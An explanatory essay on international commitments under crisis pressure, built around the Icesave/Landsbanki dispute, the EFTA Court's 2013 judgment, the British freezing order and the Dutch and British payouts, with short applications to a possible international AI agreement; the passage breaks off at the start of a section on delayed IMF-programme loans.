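# Do international commitments hold when states protect their own citizens in a crisis? Banking precedents and AI agreements

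## What do states promise each other, and who can hold them to it?

International commitments are promises that governments make to one another, such as to open a market, give up a weapon, or protect savers in a cross-border bank. Many include a duty to treat foreign people and firms as well as the state's own. Emergencies strain that duty more than most other commitments because governments answer to voters, who don't include the foreigners they promised to protect. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed in October 2008, the authorities moved deposits held in Iceland to a new bank but left savers at the British and Dutch branches out of the rescue. In June 2026, a United States order cut foreign nationals off from two AI models. An international agreement on AI would be vulnerable to the same pressure, so the record of earlier commitments can help us judge whether such an agreement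 could last.

### Treaties and political declarations

Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. It can have any title, and even an exchange of letters can be a treaty. A state is bound only if it consents, usually by signing the treaty or by ratifying it, a formal confirmation that often follows a vote in parliament. Once the treaty is in force for that state, Article 26 of the Convention requires the state to perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept").

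Under Article 27, a state cannot justify a breach by citing its own domestic law, so an emergency statute is no defence towards other states. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A country that stays out of an AI agreement would owe the members nothing under it, however much its conduct affected them.

Governments also make promises that they do not intend to be legally binding, such as joint declarations, letters of intent and many memorandums of understanding. *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026) reports that states have used such texts much more in recent decades, and that disputes have also arisen over their legal status. The difference between binding and non-binding agreements became an issue in an arbitration between Rwanda and the United Kingdom over their asylum partnership,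 which ended in 2026.

The intention of the governments involved determines whether an agreement is legally binding. The International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body for codifying international law, is drafting guidance on how to establish that intention. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the provisional wording as chair of the drafting committee. A document's label does not settle whether it is binding. An express statement that the text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient", but other provisions, such as a clause that sends disputes to a tribunal, can contradict it. Some texts deliberately combine binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova mentions the Yaoundé Code of Conduct, an agreement on piracy that is expressly non-binding except for its provision on mutual assistance.

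The remedies for a breach depend on this distinction. The Commission also wrote the general rules on breaches, the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice. Under Article 2 in the Centre for International Law's text, a state commits a wrongful act when its conduct breaches an international obligation. A political declaration creates no such obligation. If a state ignores one, other governments can protest and cool their relations with it, but they have no legal claim to compensation. Declarations still carry some legal weight because they can serve as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already signed.

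### Equal treatment, and how to test for it

National treatment is a state's duty to treat foreign persons or firms no worse than its own in a comparable situation. A state can breach this duty through direct discrimination, where a rule names nationality, for example by compensating citizens but not foreigners. Indirect discrimination, which is harder to spot, occurs when a rule mainly burdens foreigners without mentioning nationality, as a rule based on a bank branch's location may do.

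European courts use a settled test for such rules, which appears in *Judgment of the Court* (2013), the EFTA Court ruling that rejected the claim against Iceland over Landsbanki's foreign savers. (The EFTA Court hears cases about how Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway apply the single-market rules they share with the European Union.) A state must not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, unless it can show that its reason was objective and unrelated to nationality, and that the measure was proportionate to a legitimate aim.

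Suppose a bank has its head office in the fictional country of Norvia and a large branch in neighbouring Sudria, and then fails. Norvia's government announces that it will compensate every customer of the bank's branches in Norvia, up to 20,000 euros each, but no customers of the Sudrian branch. A Sudrian student with an account in Norvia's capital gets her money, while a Norvian pensioner who retired to the Sudrian coast and banks there gets nothing. The rule therefore doesn't discriminate directly by nationality, but nearly everyone it excludes is Sudrian.

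Both groups of customers have money in the same insolvent bank, so their situations seem comparable. Norvia could reply that this comparison is too crude, because its own shops and employers depend on the domestic accounts and not on the Sudrian ones. A court that accepts this reply never has to ask Norvia to justify treating the two groups differently.

If the court finds the groups comparable, Norvia has plainly treated them differently and needs a reason. "We look after our own people first" is not an acceptable reason, because it is itself based on nationality. Keeping wages and card payments moving is a better one, because it doesn't depend on nationality. It explains why Norvia dealt with the domestic accounts on the first morning. It explains much less well why the Sudrian customers should get nothing a year later, when a smaller or slower payment would not have disrupted the payment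 system. Norvia might still win if it could prove that paying them would have exhausted its foreign currency. How strictly judges examine that kind of claim in the middle of a financial collapse often decides the case.

National treatment is also a relative promise. It entitles foreigners only to the same treatment as locals, so Norvia would comply with it by paying nobody. A foreigner who wants a guaranteed sum needs a different kind of commitment.

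### Results and efforts

An obligation of result requires a state to bring about an outcome. An obligation of effort requires it to set up a system or to try properly, and the state can fulfil it even if the outcome is bad. A deposit-guarantee scheme, for example, is a fund, normally paid for by banks, that compensates depositors up to a limit when a bank fails. A promise that every saver will receive 20,000 euros within three months is an obligation of result, while a promise to maintain such a scheme is closer to an obligation of effort.

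Some obligations do not fit clearly into either category. The EFTA Court described a range of obligations in European directives, which are laws that set an aim and let each state choose the means. Some directives require a state to pass legislation and let courts or officials review compliance with it. Others require it to take the necessary measures towards goals stated in general, unquantifiable terms. Still others require a precise result by a certain date.

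A government that promises to protect bank deposits may be promising that depositors will get their money in all circumstances, or only that it will set up and run an effective, adequately funded scheme. Outsiders cannot tell which until the scheme runs out of money. Waibel (2010), in *Iceland's Financial Crisis*, described the dispute over which of these Iceland owed while it was still unresolved. Billions of dollars depended on the answer, and the governments had not settled it before the bank failed.

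The drafters of an AI agreement would face the same choice. A state could promise that no company on its territory will train a model using more than a stated amount of compute (the specialised chips that AI models require, and the calculations done on them). Or it could promise to license companies and inspect them. The first is a promise of result, which governments resist because it puts the risk of failure on the state. The second is a promise of effort, which is easier to accept, but other states then have to judge whether the licensing was adequate, which is much easier to dispute than whether a training run over the limit took place.

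Promises to prevent something are also hard to enforce in advance, because under Article 14 of the 2001 rules, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. If a state promised to prevent the theft of a powerful model, lax security alone would not break the promise, and other governments would have no completed breach to complain of until the model was stolen. An agreement meant to allow earlier action has to include separate security duties.

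### Four questions to ask of any case

It helps to put the same questions, in the same order, to every episode in which a state appears to have favoured its own citizens:

1. What did the state promise, and did it mean to bind itself legally?
2. Did the promise cover the emergency that actually happened?
3. If it did, was there a valid excuse, such as necessity or a security exception?
4. If there was a breach, what followed?

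Whether a promise covers an emergency and whether the emergency excuses breaking it are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse, and governments in trouble have some interest in confusing them. If the promise never covered the emergency, the state has not breached it and owes nothing under it. If the state is merely excused, the general rules of international law require it to perform again once the circumstances end, and whether it owes compensation in the meantime remains open.

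The fourth question is partly legal and partly factual. Legally, the responsible state must stop the breach if it is continuing and make full reparation, which can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying for the damage, or acknowledging the wrong and apologising. It must also still perform the original promise, because paying damages does not release a state from a treaty. The factual part is whether any of this happened, which the legal texts don't show.

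### Who can act on a breach

The most developed arrangement is a treaty with its own surveillance body and court. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway have such an arrangement, under which the EFTA Surveillance Authority can pursue a government without waiting for another state to complain. The authority first sends a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and if the government still disagrees, it goes to the EFTA Court. The process is thorough but slow. According to the EFTA Court, the authority sent Iceland its letter in May 2010, extended the deadline for a reply three times, delivered its opinion in June 2011 and went to court that December. The court gave its judgment in January 2013, more than four years after the bank had failed. The authority had asked the court to declare that Iceland had broken its obligations and to award the authority its legal costs.

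Where no standing court exists, states can agree to arbitration, in which both sides accept a panel's decision as binding. They can agree to this in the treaty or after a dispute begins. Many investment treaties also let a foreign investor bring a claim directly, without having to persuade its own government to act.

Domestic courts are a third possibility, and often the only one for an individual. Under the law that Iceland shares with the European Union, a state may have to compensate people harmed by its breach. The EFTA Court did not address that question in the case before it, and the European Commission argued that a national court would have to decide it. In many countries, however, judges can apply a treaty only as far as national legislation allows. An emergency law may therefore block the claim at home, even though it is no defence under international law.

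Under the 2001 rules, an injured state can demand that the wrongdoer stop the breach and repair the damage. If the promise protects an interest shared by a group of states, any member of the group can make the same demands on behalf of the victims. That would matter for AI, since a dangerous training run might threaten every party to an agreement without yet having injured any one of them.

Reciprocity gives such demands force, because a state that breaks its promises can expect others to do the same. A serious enough breach can entitle the other parties to suspend or end the treaty. They can also respond with retorsion, which means unfriendly but legal acts such as cutting voluntary aid or limiting diplomatic contacts.

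International law lets an injured state take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, to make the wrongdoer comply again. If one country unlawfully seizes another's assets, for example, the victim might suspend a trade concession that it would normally have to honour. The International Law Commission (2001) explained in its commentary on the rules that the response need not concern the same obligation as the breach. Otherwise, when a state broke a promise about the treatment of people, the injured state's only countermeasure would be to mistreat the other side's citizens in return.

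States may take countermeasures only under strict conditions. The injured state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, reversible as far as possible, and aimed only at the responsible state. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. They must end once the wrongdoer complies, because their purpose is to induce compliance, not to punish. A state that takes countermeasures also risks committing a breach of its own if it is mistaken about the original one. Under an AI agreement with poor monitoring, states would find that risk hard to accept, because the evidence of a violation would usually be open to dispute.

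### Why there is no police force

None of these enforcers is like a police force, which can act against people without their consent. International law developed among states that recognise no government above them. States choose which treaties to join, and for the most part they also choose whether to accept the authority of courts and arbitrators. The 2001 rules did not change this. The International Law Commission noted that these rules could not create a compulsory system for settling disputes, and left that to states.

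The United Nations Security Council comes closest to being an exception, because it can order sanctions or authorise armed force. But its job is to deal with threats to international peace, not to enforce treaties in general, and any of its five permanent members can veto these measures. Those members include the United States and China, the two states whose participation an AI agreement would need most.

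So enforcement falls largely to the states that a breach has harmed, and some are better able to enforce than others. The International Law Commission called countermeasures a feature of a "decentralised system" and warned that they are open to abuse, especially because states are unequal in practice. A large economy that suspends a trade concession can expect the other state to feel the loss, but a small economy with the same legal right may have very little to withhold from a large one.

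## Why did Iceland win the case over foreign depositors?

Iceland won because the EFTA Court read the country's commitment narrowly, and because the surveillance authority sought a remedy that was not available under the ban on discrimination. European law required Iceland to have a deposit-guarantee scheme, and it had one. The judges found that the state had no duty to pay when nearly the whole banking system collapsed and the scheme ran out of money. They accepted that savers in Iceland and abroad were in comparable situations when the bank failed. But they did not rule on whether Iceland could lawfully rescue only domestic savers, because the authority had left that question out of its case.

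### The bargain behind foreign branches

Iceland takes part in the European Union's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). A bank licensed in one member country can open branches in all the others without a new licence. The home state, where the bank has its head office, supervises the bank's solvency. Under Directive 94/19/EC, the 1994 law on deposit guarantees, the home state's guarantee scheme also covered savers at branches abroad, at that time up to at least 20,000 euros each. In return, the EFTA Court noted, host states, where the branches are located, could no longer cite the protection of depositors as a reason to obstruct a bank from another member country.

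Iceland's scheme, the Depositors' and Investors' Guarantee Fund, opened in January 2000 as a private foundation financed by the banks. It had to hold assets worth at least 1% of the previous year's average guaranteed deposits. That may be enough when one small bank fails, but if nearly all the banks fail together, the minimum covers about one cent of each guaranteed euro. The fund's board could borrow to cover a shortfall if it saw compelling reasons to.

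The state sold Landsbanki in 2002, and the bank expanded abroad quickly. By 2006 Icelandic banks were finding it harder to borrow on international markets. *The outer reach of state obligations under deposit guarantee schemes* (Petursson and Sigurbjörnsdottir, 2013) suggests that this led them to seek foreign savers. Landsbanki launched online accounts under the name Icesave in Britain in October 2006. British customers rushed to withdraw their money between February and April 2008, and on 29 May the bank began taking deposits in Amsterdam. When Landsbanki failed that October, Icesave held around 5.3 billion euros in Britain and 1.7 billion in the Netherlands. Both branches had joined the host country's deposit guarantee scheme for extra cover, but the Icelandic fund was responsible for the first 20,000 euros of each depositor's savings.

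### Two savers, from October 2008 to October 2009

Two hypothetical Landsbanki customers each have the equivalent of 20,000 euros. Katrín banks in Reykjavik and saves in krónur, the Icelandic currency. Willem opened an Icesave account in Amsterdam in the summer of 2008.

On 6 October 2008 the Icesave websites stopped working, and Willem lost access to his money. The same day, the Icelandic government announced that it would fully cover deposits in domestic banks and their branches in Iceland. Parliament passed the Emergency Act, which provided for new banks and let the Financial Supervisory Authority, Iceland's banking supervisor, take over failing ones. The Act also put depositors, including those abroad, ahead of other creditors in a bankruptcy. The supervisor took control of Landsbanki on 7 October, and the next day Britain froze the bank's British assets.

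Between 9 and 22 October the supervisor moved the domestic deposits to a new state-owned bank, New Landsbanki. Katrín's account was among them, and she could use her money throughout. Willem's account stayed in the old bank, along with that bank's foreign debts.

On 27 October the supervisor declared that Landsbanki had been unable to pay its Icesave customers. Under the directive, such a declaration triggers the guarantee, so the Icelandic fund had to pay Willem his 20,000 euros, normally within three months. Katrín neither had nor needed a claim on the fund.

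Willem got his money by the end of the year from the Netherlands, which compensated account holders up to 100,000 euros each. Britain paid its retail savers in full. Both governments did this to prevent runs on their other banks, then claimed against the Icelandic fund. The directive allowed up to three extensions of three months in exceptional circumstances, and Iceland used all of them. When the final deadline passed on 23 October 2009, the fund had paid nothing to the Icesave savers or to the governments that had compensated them.

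Katrín also had problems. The króna was losing value, and on 28 November 2008 Iceland introduced capital controls as part of a programme with the International Monetary Fund. With few exceptions, she could send money abroad only to buy goods and services. Iceland did not lift the controls until 14 March 2017, according to the law-office website herdis.is.

Iceland's lawyers argued in court that it was unclear whether domestic savers were better off, since creditors like Willem now stood to recover everything from the old bank in a currency they could freely convert. The argument is weak for an ordinary saver, because Katrín could pay her rent in October 2008, while Willem would have had to wait for the liquidators without the Dutch payment. By late 2013, the liquidators had paid only about half of the depositors' priority claims, although they still expected to pay them in full.

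### Did the state itself have to pay?

The surveillance authority argued that the directive imposed an obligation of result. Under this reading, savers had to receive their 20,000 euros on time, and the state had to pay if no other source of funds was available.

The authority's best argument concerned the bargain between home and host states. According to the EFTA Court's report for the hearing, which summarises the written arguments, the authority doubted that governments would have given up their power to restrict foreign banks in exchange for a guarantee scheme of any strength, however weak. It also thought lawmakers could not have intended savers to have less protection when they were in more danger. The directive mentioned exceptional circumstances only as a reason to delay payment.

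The European Commission intervened in support of the authority, which it had never done before at the EFTA Court. It added that the directive was written for bank failures, including those that supervision had not prevented, and so still applied when banks failed. The Commission also disputed that taxpayers would necessarily have had to pay, because Iceland could have required the remaining and newly created banks to contribute to the fund, or the fund could have taken out long-term loans.

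The Netherlands and the United Kingdom read the directive in the same way. They also argued against Iceland's fallback defence of *force majeure*, the claim that abnormal events beyond its control had prevented it from paying. They said a state could use only the exceptions written into the directive. Even if other excuses were available, they argued, Iceland had neither told the authority about its difficulties nor suggested solutions, and it had mostly made general assertions when it needed to prove that an adequate scheme was absolutely impossible. The Netherlands warned that the directive would lose much of its effect if governments could plead a shortage of money.

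The authority argued that Iceland could have obtained the necessary funds through an agreement it negotiated with Britain and the Netherlands in June 2009. Iceland answered that the agreement only set a schedule for repaying the two governments, long after the deadline. The agreement never took effect, and Icelandic voters rejected repayment deals in two referendums.

The Government of Iceland's *Defence* (2012) relied mainly on the scale of the collapse. About 85% of the banking system had failed within a few days, and the sums the fund guaranteed exceeded the state's annual tax revenue. The government cited a calculation by the University of Iceland's Institute of Economic Studies that funding deposit guarantees in a system-wide crisis would cost EU countries an average of 83% of their annual economic output. It argued that a duty that expensive would need the clearest possible wording.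 Norway and Liechtenstein, which would have been bound by the same interpretation, also opposed automatic state liability.

The judges began with the directive's wording. Under Article 3, states had to ensure that a guarantee scheme existed, recognise it officially and carry out some supervision. Under Article 7, schemes "shall stipulate" cover of 20,000 euros. The court took this to mean that a state had to have rules requiring the cover, but did not have to supply the money. Article 7 also gave savers a right to sue, but only against the scheme. Article 10, which set the three-month deadline, was about procedure.

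The court found support in an amendment that the EU had adopted in March 2009, after the crash. Under the new text, member states "shall ensure" the cover. The judges reasoned that if lawmakers had needed new wording to make states responsible, the old wording had not done so. The authority concluded instead that the amendment only spelled out an existing duty. Legislators amend laws for both reasons, so this was not the strongest part of the ruling.

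The judges next considered the directive's purpose. According to its preamble, banks bear the cost of guarantee schemes, but that cost must not put the banking system at risk. When one bank fails and the fund runs short, the remaining banks make up the difference, as in mutual insurance. In Iceland, 93% of the commercial banking sector had failed by March 2009, so there was almost nobody left to contribute. The state could only have guaranteed a loan to the fund or paid the money itself.

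The court saw two objections to requiring the state to rescue the guarantee scheme. One was the effect on competition. The directive let a bank stay out of a scheme if it had equivalent protection, but not if that protection was a state guarantee, which would have given the bank an advantage over its rivals. Requiring the state to rescue the scheme would have had a similar effect.

The other was moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when someone else will bear the loss. The court quoted the economist Joseph Stiglitz on this, which Petursson and Sigurbjörnsdottir say it had never done in a judgment before. The argument is more convincing for banks than for savers. Willem believed his 20,000 euros were safe whoever stood behind the guarantee, so a further promise from the state would hardly have made him more careless. But banks might put less into a fund they expect the state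 to rescue.

The Commission's own documents probably hurt its case more than any of this. In its original 1992 proposal, it wrote that public help for an exhausted scheme might prove necessary but was generally undesirable. In a 2010 impact assessment, two years after the Icelandic collapse, it wrote that the directive did not legally oblige governments to step in during a systemic crisis. The largest failure it considered there was of a bank with 7.25% of eligible deposits. These documents made it hard to argue that Iceland should have known it had to cover the failure of almost its whole banking system.

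One passage in the 1992 proposal, however, supports the opposite view. The drafters had let national governments manage the schemes only after receiving assurances that the financing was sound enough to pay all covered depositors, including those at foreign branches. The court quoted this as evidence that states had discretion, but it is also evidence that the drafters expected states to use that discretion to make sure the schemes could pay these depositors.

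In paragraph 178 the court concluded that the directive did not require Iceland itself to ensure payment "in a systemic crisis of the magnitude experienced in Iceland". Iceland had argued more broadly that the directive never required a state to back the fund, whatever the size of the failure, and said it was not asking for an exception for systemic crises. Much of the court's analysis supports this broader position, but the conclusion does not go that far. It leaves some doubt about whether a state must pay when its fund runs out of money after a single mid-sized bank fails.

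Since the promise did not cover the emergency, Iceland needed no excuse for failing to pay. The court therefore did not rule on *force majeure*, and its judgment sets no precedent on whether a financial collapse excuses a state from a promise that does cover such a collapse.

The authority also argued that the fund should be treated as part of the state, because a central bank official managed it and a ministry employee chaired its board. The court found that this was irrelevant to what the directive required, and that the evidence of state control was insufficient in any case.

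### Why the directive's equality rule did not help

The authority also argued that even if Iceland had no general duty to pay, the government could not protect savers at home and leave those abroad with nothing. The directive required each scheme to cover foreign branches, and according to its preamble, the same scheme must protect all of a failed bank's depositors.

The court agreed that the directive required equal treatment, but only in how the guarantee fund treated and paid depositors. The fund had paid neither Katrín nor Willem, and it had no part in moving Katrín's account to New Landsbanki. The supervisor had done that under the Emergency Act, completing the transfer on 22 October, five days before the declaration that triggered the guarantee. Domestic deposits had therefore never become "unavailable", the directive's condition for protection, so the fund did not have two groups of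 depositors to treat differently.

The Commission had already objected to this reasoning. It argued that domestic savers had kept access to their covered deposits and foreign savers had not, whichever institution was responsible.

The order of events strengthens that objection, because the same supervisor decided on the transfer and issued the declaration. On the court's reading, a government that acts quickly enough can move its residents' accounts out of a failing bank and then trigger the guarantee for everyone else, without the directive's equality rule applying. Nothing in the judgment suggests that Iceland chose the dates for this purpose, and the declaration came within the 21 days the directive allowed, but another government could use the same sequence deliberately.

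### The claim that the authority did not bring

The remaining claim relied on Article 4 of the EEA Agreement, a general ban on discrimination by nationality that applies to governments as well as guarantee funds. Iceland's rescue had depended on the account's location rather than the saver's nationality, so the charge was indirect discrimination.

The court began with the usual test and found in paragraph 219 that savers in Iceland were comparable to those in Britain and the Netherlands. When the transfer took place, all of them had deposits in the same insolvent Icelandic bank. The court would normally then have established a difference in treatment and asked whether Iceland had a good enough reason for it.

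The judges stopped there because the authority had framed its case narrowly. It alleged only that Iceland had not ensured the minimum compensation for foreign savers by the deadline. It said it was not challenging Iceland's failure to move all the foreign deposits to New Landsbanki, and it expressly reserved its view on whether Iceland could justify treating domestic and foreign savers differently above that minimum.

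The court decided that a ban on discrimination could not create a specific duty to pay each foreign saver up to 20,000 euros. The ban requires equal treatment, and the minimum payment would not have made foreign savers equal to domestic savers, who had kept their whole deposits.

Katrín and Willem had only 20,000 euros each, so their case doesn't show the point clearly. If each had saved 60,000, Katrín would have kept all of it, while Willem would have received a third from Iceland under the authority's claim. Iceland stressed this in its defence, saying that the authority was complaining about different treatment and then asking for different treatment. The reasoning is consistent, but its effect is odd. A claim for part of what domestic savers received failed, when a claim for equal treatment might have forced Iceland to justify itself.

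The authority may have been reluctant to challenge the transfer because of its own earlier decisions. In December 2010 it had closed seven cases that began with complaints about Iceland's conduct in financial services and capital movements. In closing them, it said that a banking system is vital to society as a whole, and the Government of Iceland quoted this remark against it. The authority replied that those complaints, which came from the banks' commercial creditors, raised a different issue.

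It would also have been hard to argue that New Landsbanki should have taken on billions of euros in foreign deposits, which Iceland maintained could have destroyed confidence in the rescue. Britain and the Netherlands did not help make this argument. Like the other governments, they did not mention discrimination in their written observations.

Both sides had nevertheless argued about whether Iceland could justify the difference in treatment, and their arguments suggest how a fuller case might have gone. The authority noted that Iceland had rescued every domestic deposit, even those with no special connection to the country's payment system. It claimed that no other EEA state had distinguished between savers at domestic and foreign branches during the crisis. The Commission argued that leaving foreign savers out was unnecessary because Iceland could have made its new, recapitalised banks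 pay into the guarantee fund.

Iceland replied that the domestic branches were essential for the economy to function and the foreign ones were not. Its Supreme Court had described the situation as complex and dangerous, with a risk of great distress for the public. As in the Norvia example, this is a better explanation for putting domestic accounts first than for leaving foreign savers unpaid for a year, particularly if the new banks could have afforded contributions by then.

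### The remark about discretion

After rejecting the claim, the court added "for the sake of completeness" in paragraph 227 that EEA states have "a wide margin of discretion" over fundamental choices of economic policy in a systemic crisis. Even if the authority had framed its case differently, the court wrote, this discretion would have to be considered as a possible justification.

Lawyers call a comment like this an *obiter dictum*, a remark that does not affect the result. The claim had already failed because Article 4 created no duty to make the specific payment, so Iceland had no breach to justify.

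The court took the idea from its earlier ruling in *Pálmi Sigmarsson v Seðlabanki Íslands*, a dispute with Iceland's central bank that a Reykjavik court referred to it in February 2011. The dispute was over a capital control that stopped people from bringing krónur bought on the offshore market into Iceland. In December 2011 the EFTA Court found the rule compatible with Article 43 of the EEA Agreement. Deciding whether the article's conditions were met required a complex assessment of the whole economy, so the court gave states wide discretion both in making that assessment and in choosing their measures.

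But Article 43 is an escape clause, a provision that lets a state depart from its obligations for a time under stated conditions. Iceland followed the procedure by notifying two EEA committees on the day it introduced the controls and reporting later changes, and neither committee objected. The ban on discrimination in Article 4 has no comparable emergency procedure. A government that relied on paragraph 227 would be claiming the freedom of an escape clause without having to meet its conditions.

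The remark limits the margin to systemic crises in which the state has "duly proven" certain circumstances, which the court did not specify. The margin is also only a possible justification, so a court could still find that a measure went too far.

The surveillance authority itself continued to accept Iceland's capital measures. In 2016 it found the rules on offshore króna assets compatible with the EEA Agreement, as the Government of Iceland's *Iceland welcomes announcement by EFTA Surveillance Authority* (2016) reported. The foreign minister said the decision acknowledged Iceland's full right to act to guarantee economic stability. But this decision was also about capital controls, and it did not settle how far a state may favour its domestic savers.

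Petursson and Sigurbjörnsdottir expected governments to use paragraph 227 to defend their crisis policies. They also discussed *Hogan*, a judgment that seemed to weigh against such a defense. The European Union's Court of Justice decided the case in April 2013, three months after the Icesave ruling. It concerned Irish workers whose employer had become insolvent, and the court held that a country's economic situation could not justify less protection for their benefits.

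The two authors doubted that *Hogan* overruled Icesave, even indirectly, because the EU court had not mentioned Icesave and a pension shortfall is much less likely than a bank failure to set off a chain reaction. Their distinction is reasonable, but after *Hogan* a government with an expensive promise to keep could not assume that every European court would defer to it in a crisis.

### Critics and defenders

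The British and Dutch claims at stake came to roughly 4 billion euros plus interest, according to Brussels Report, an opinion site that regards the judgment as a victory for Icelandic taxpayers. The judgment formally bound only the parties. But it was the first on deposit protection during the financial crisis, according to *EU law impact on deposit protection in the financial crisis* (2014), so lawyers elsewhere read it for its implications for their own guarantee schemes.

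The law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells argued in *A bunch of perfectly useless deposit-guarantee schemes will do* that the court had greatly reduced the potential effectiveness of deposit guarantees across Europe, even under the directive as amended in 2009. On the amended directive he went further than the judges, who had said that the new wording appeared to oblige states to ensure a certain level of cover, and had left open whether this applied to a crisis of any size.

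Central Banking's *Efta court's Icesave ruling leaves European deposit insurance in tatters* called the result a Pyrrhic victory for Iceland and other small EEA members. If a small country's government doesn't have to back its deposit guarantee fund, a saver in Amsterdam has good reason to prefer a bank from a larger country with a bigger fund.

The ruling also had defenders, including Michael Waibel, who had written about the dispute before the judgment and welcomed the outcome in *Iceland not responsible for the liabilities of its deposit insurance scheme* (2013). He saw it as legal support for keeping private debts separate from public ones unless a state has expressly taken them on. He thought parliaments, not courts, should decide whether taxpayers guarantee bank deposits.

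Waibel was less impressed by the treatment of discrimination, which he said the court had dismissed briefly and on a formal ground. He also misread the judgment, writing that the court had found the two groups of savers were not in a comparable situation. The court said they were, and the claim failed because of what the authority had asked for. This matters for using the case as a precedent, because a finding that the groups were not comparable would have cleared Iceland of discrimination altogether.

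Tucker (2013), who follows trade disputes, was struck by how much more delicately the judges treated discrimination than the World Trade Organization does.

Kelsey (2015) argued in *Crisis in Iceland* that the court was right about both the directive's text and its aims. He stressed that forcing Iceland to pay could have turned a banking crisis into a default by the state, which would have hurt consumers more than the failure of the guarantee did. But he doubted that the decision would be much use as a precedent, because the judges had relied so heavily on the size of the collapse and the EU had since changed the directive. He noted that even the 2009 version did not explicitly require a state to pay when its scheme fails.

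Petursson and Sigurbjörnsdottir agreed with the court that a state is liable only if the law imposes a clear and precise duty, and that this directive did not. They criticized the law itself, however. Neither was a complete outsider, since Petursson had been a deputy director at the surveillance authority until 2004 and Sigurbjörnsdottir was a legal adviser at Iceland's interior ministry.

They complained that the directive had let banks from small states collect deposits on a large scale in much bigger countries, backed only by a small state's guarantee fund. Few if any funds in the EU could have coped with even a medium-sized failure, let alone a systemic one. They concluded that banks could sensibly take savings across borders only if the guarantee also applied across borders, and they favoured a single scheme for all of Europe.

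## How did other states respond to Iceland, and how were the rules rewritten?

Britain and the Netherlands compensated their own savers and then spent more than seven years getting the money back. Britain froze Landsbanki's assets, and other lenders held back loans that Iceland needed. Under this pressure, Iceland's government signed repayment agreements, but its voters rejected them twice. The pressure brought in very little money. Nearly all the money recovered came from the failed bank's assets, because Icelandic law put depositors ahead of the bank's other creditors. The European Union has since required deposit guarantee schemes to collect funds in advance, but its rules still leave unclear whether a state must pay when a scheme runs out of money.

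### The freezing order

On 8 October 2008, the day after Iceland's financial supervisor took over Landsbanki, the British Treasury issued *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008*. It took effect at 10:10, before Parliament received it at noon. It prohibited anyone in the United Kingdom, and British citizens and companies elsewhere, from moving the bank's funds or releasing them to the bank without a licence. The order also named Iceland's government, central bank and financial supervisor, but froze their funds only if those funds related to Landsbanki. Anyone who broke the order faced up to two years in prison.

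The order caused uproar in Iceland because it was made under the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*. But section 4 of the Act does not require any link to terrorism. The Treasury must reasonably believe that a foreign government or someone living abroad has harmed or is likely to harm the British economy, or has threatened or is likely to threaten the life or property of British nationals or residents. According to the official notes on *Part 2* of the Act, these powers replaced a similar power from 1964. An order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after two years in any case.

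The Treasury therefore did not have to prove that Iceland had broken an international commitment, but its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* still called the exclusion of overseas depositors discrimination by nationality and unlawful under EEA rules. Britain did not repeat this charge in its written observations to the EFTA Court.

The memorandum also gave a more practical reason for the freeze, which was to keep Landsbanki's assets in Britain until the position of British creditors became clearer. A freeze for that purpose resembles the urgent countermeasures that an injured state may take to preserve its rights without first offering to negotiate, but no international court decided whether it qualified as one. According to Waibel, Iceland considered challenging the freeze in the English courts and bringing an international claim, but chose to negotiate.

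The freeze had effects beyond Landsbanki. Iceland's central bank blamed it for problems with payments to and from the country, and Iceland's government said it had contributed to the collapse of Kaupthing, another large bank. On 17 October, HM Treasury clarified in its *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2008) that the order did not freeze the funds of any other Icelandic bank. Criticism came from within Britain too. Iceland's ambassador wrote to nearly 1,400 members of Parliament, citing the House of Commons Treasury Committee's view that the freeze had made Britain an active participant in the crisis (Government of Iceland, 2009).

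Britain ended the freeze on 15 June 2009 through *The Landsbanki Freezing (Revocation) Order 2009*, ten days after Iceland signed a repayment agreement. *Summary of Government Interventions Iceland*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the revocation as a step taken under that agreement. The Landsbanki Resolution Committee, which was winding up the bank, welcomed the decision in *The British Parliament passed the Statutory Instrument Landsbanki Freezing (Revocation) Order 2009* (2009) because it would help to get the best price for the assets.

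The freeze worked as a holding measure. For eight months it stopped anyone from moving the British assets to Iceland and using them in the domestic rescue, which was what the Treasury feared. It also gave Britain something to offer in return for Iceland's signature on an agreement. But Britain lifted the freeze before the agreement took effect, so it no longer had that leverage when Icelandic voters rejected the deal.

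### The payouts to savers

The Netherlands and Britain paid savers without waiting for a settlement. Until 7 October 2008, the Dutch deposit guarantee scheme covered at most 40,000 euros, and savers bore a tenth of any loss on the second 20,000. The government raised the limit to 100,000 euros that day, according to the Dutch parliament's inquiry (Tweede Kamer, *Hoofdstuk 7 Icesave*). The Dutch central bank then paid out 1.635 billion euros. Dutch banks bore 208 million of this and the state bore the rest (Dutch Ministry of Finance, *Brief van de Minister van Financiën*, 2014). British taxpayers paid 4.5 billion pounds.

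These payouts protected more than 300,000 people. They also meant that any money Iceland owed was now owed to two much larger governments rather than to families who had lost their savings. That probably made it easier for Icelandic voters to refuse to pay.

The payouts did not cover local authorities, which both countries excluded from their guarantee schemes. In total, 123 British public bodies had 920 million pounds in Icelandic banks. They had to either wait for the liquidators or sell their claims, and about a hundred British local authorities sold theirs in 2014. Local authorities in Iceland kept their deposits in full.

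### Did lenders delay loans to force a settlement?

Some states did, and the evidence is clearest for the Nordic countries, whose loans were part of the rescue programme led by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Iceland's banking collapse had left it short of foreign currency, and the IMF would not release its own money unless the whole programme had enough funding.

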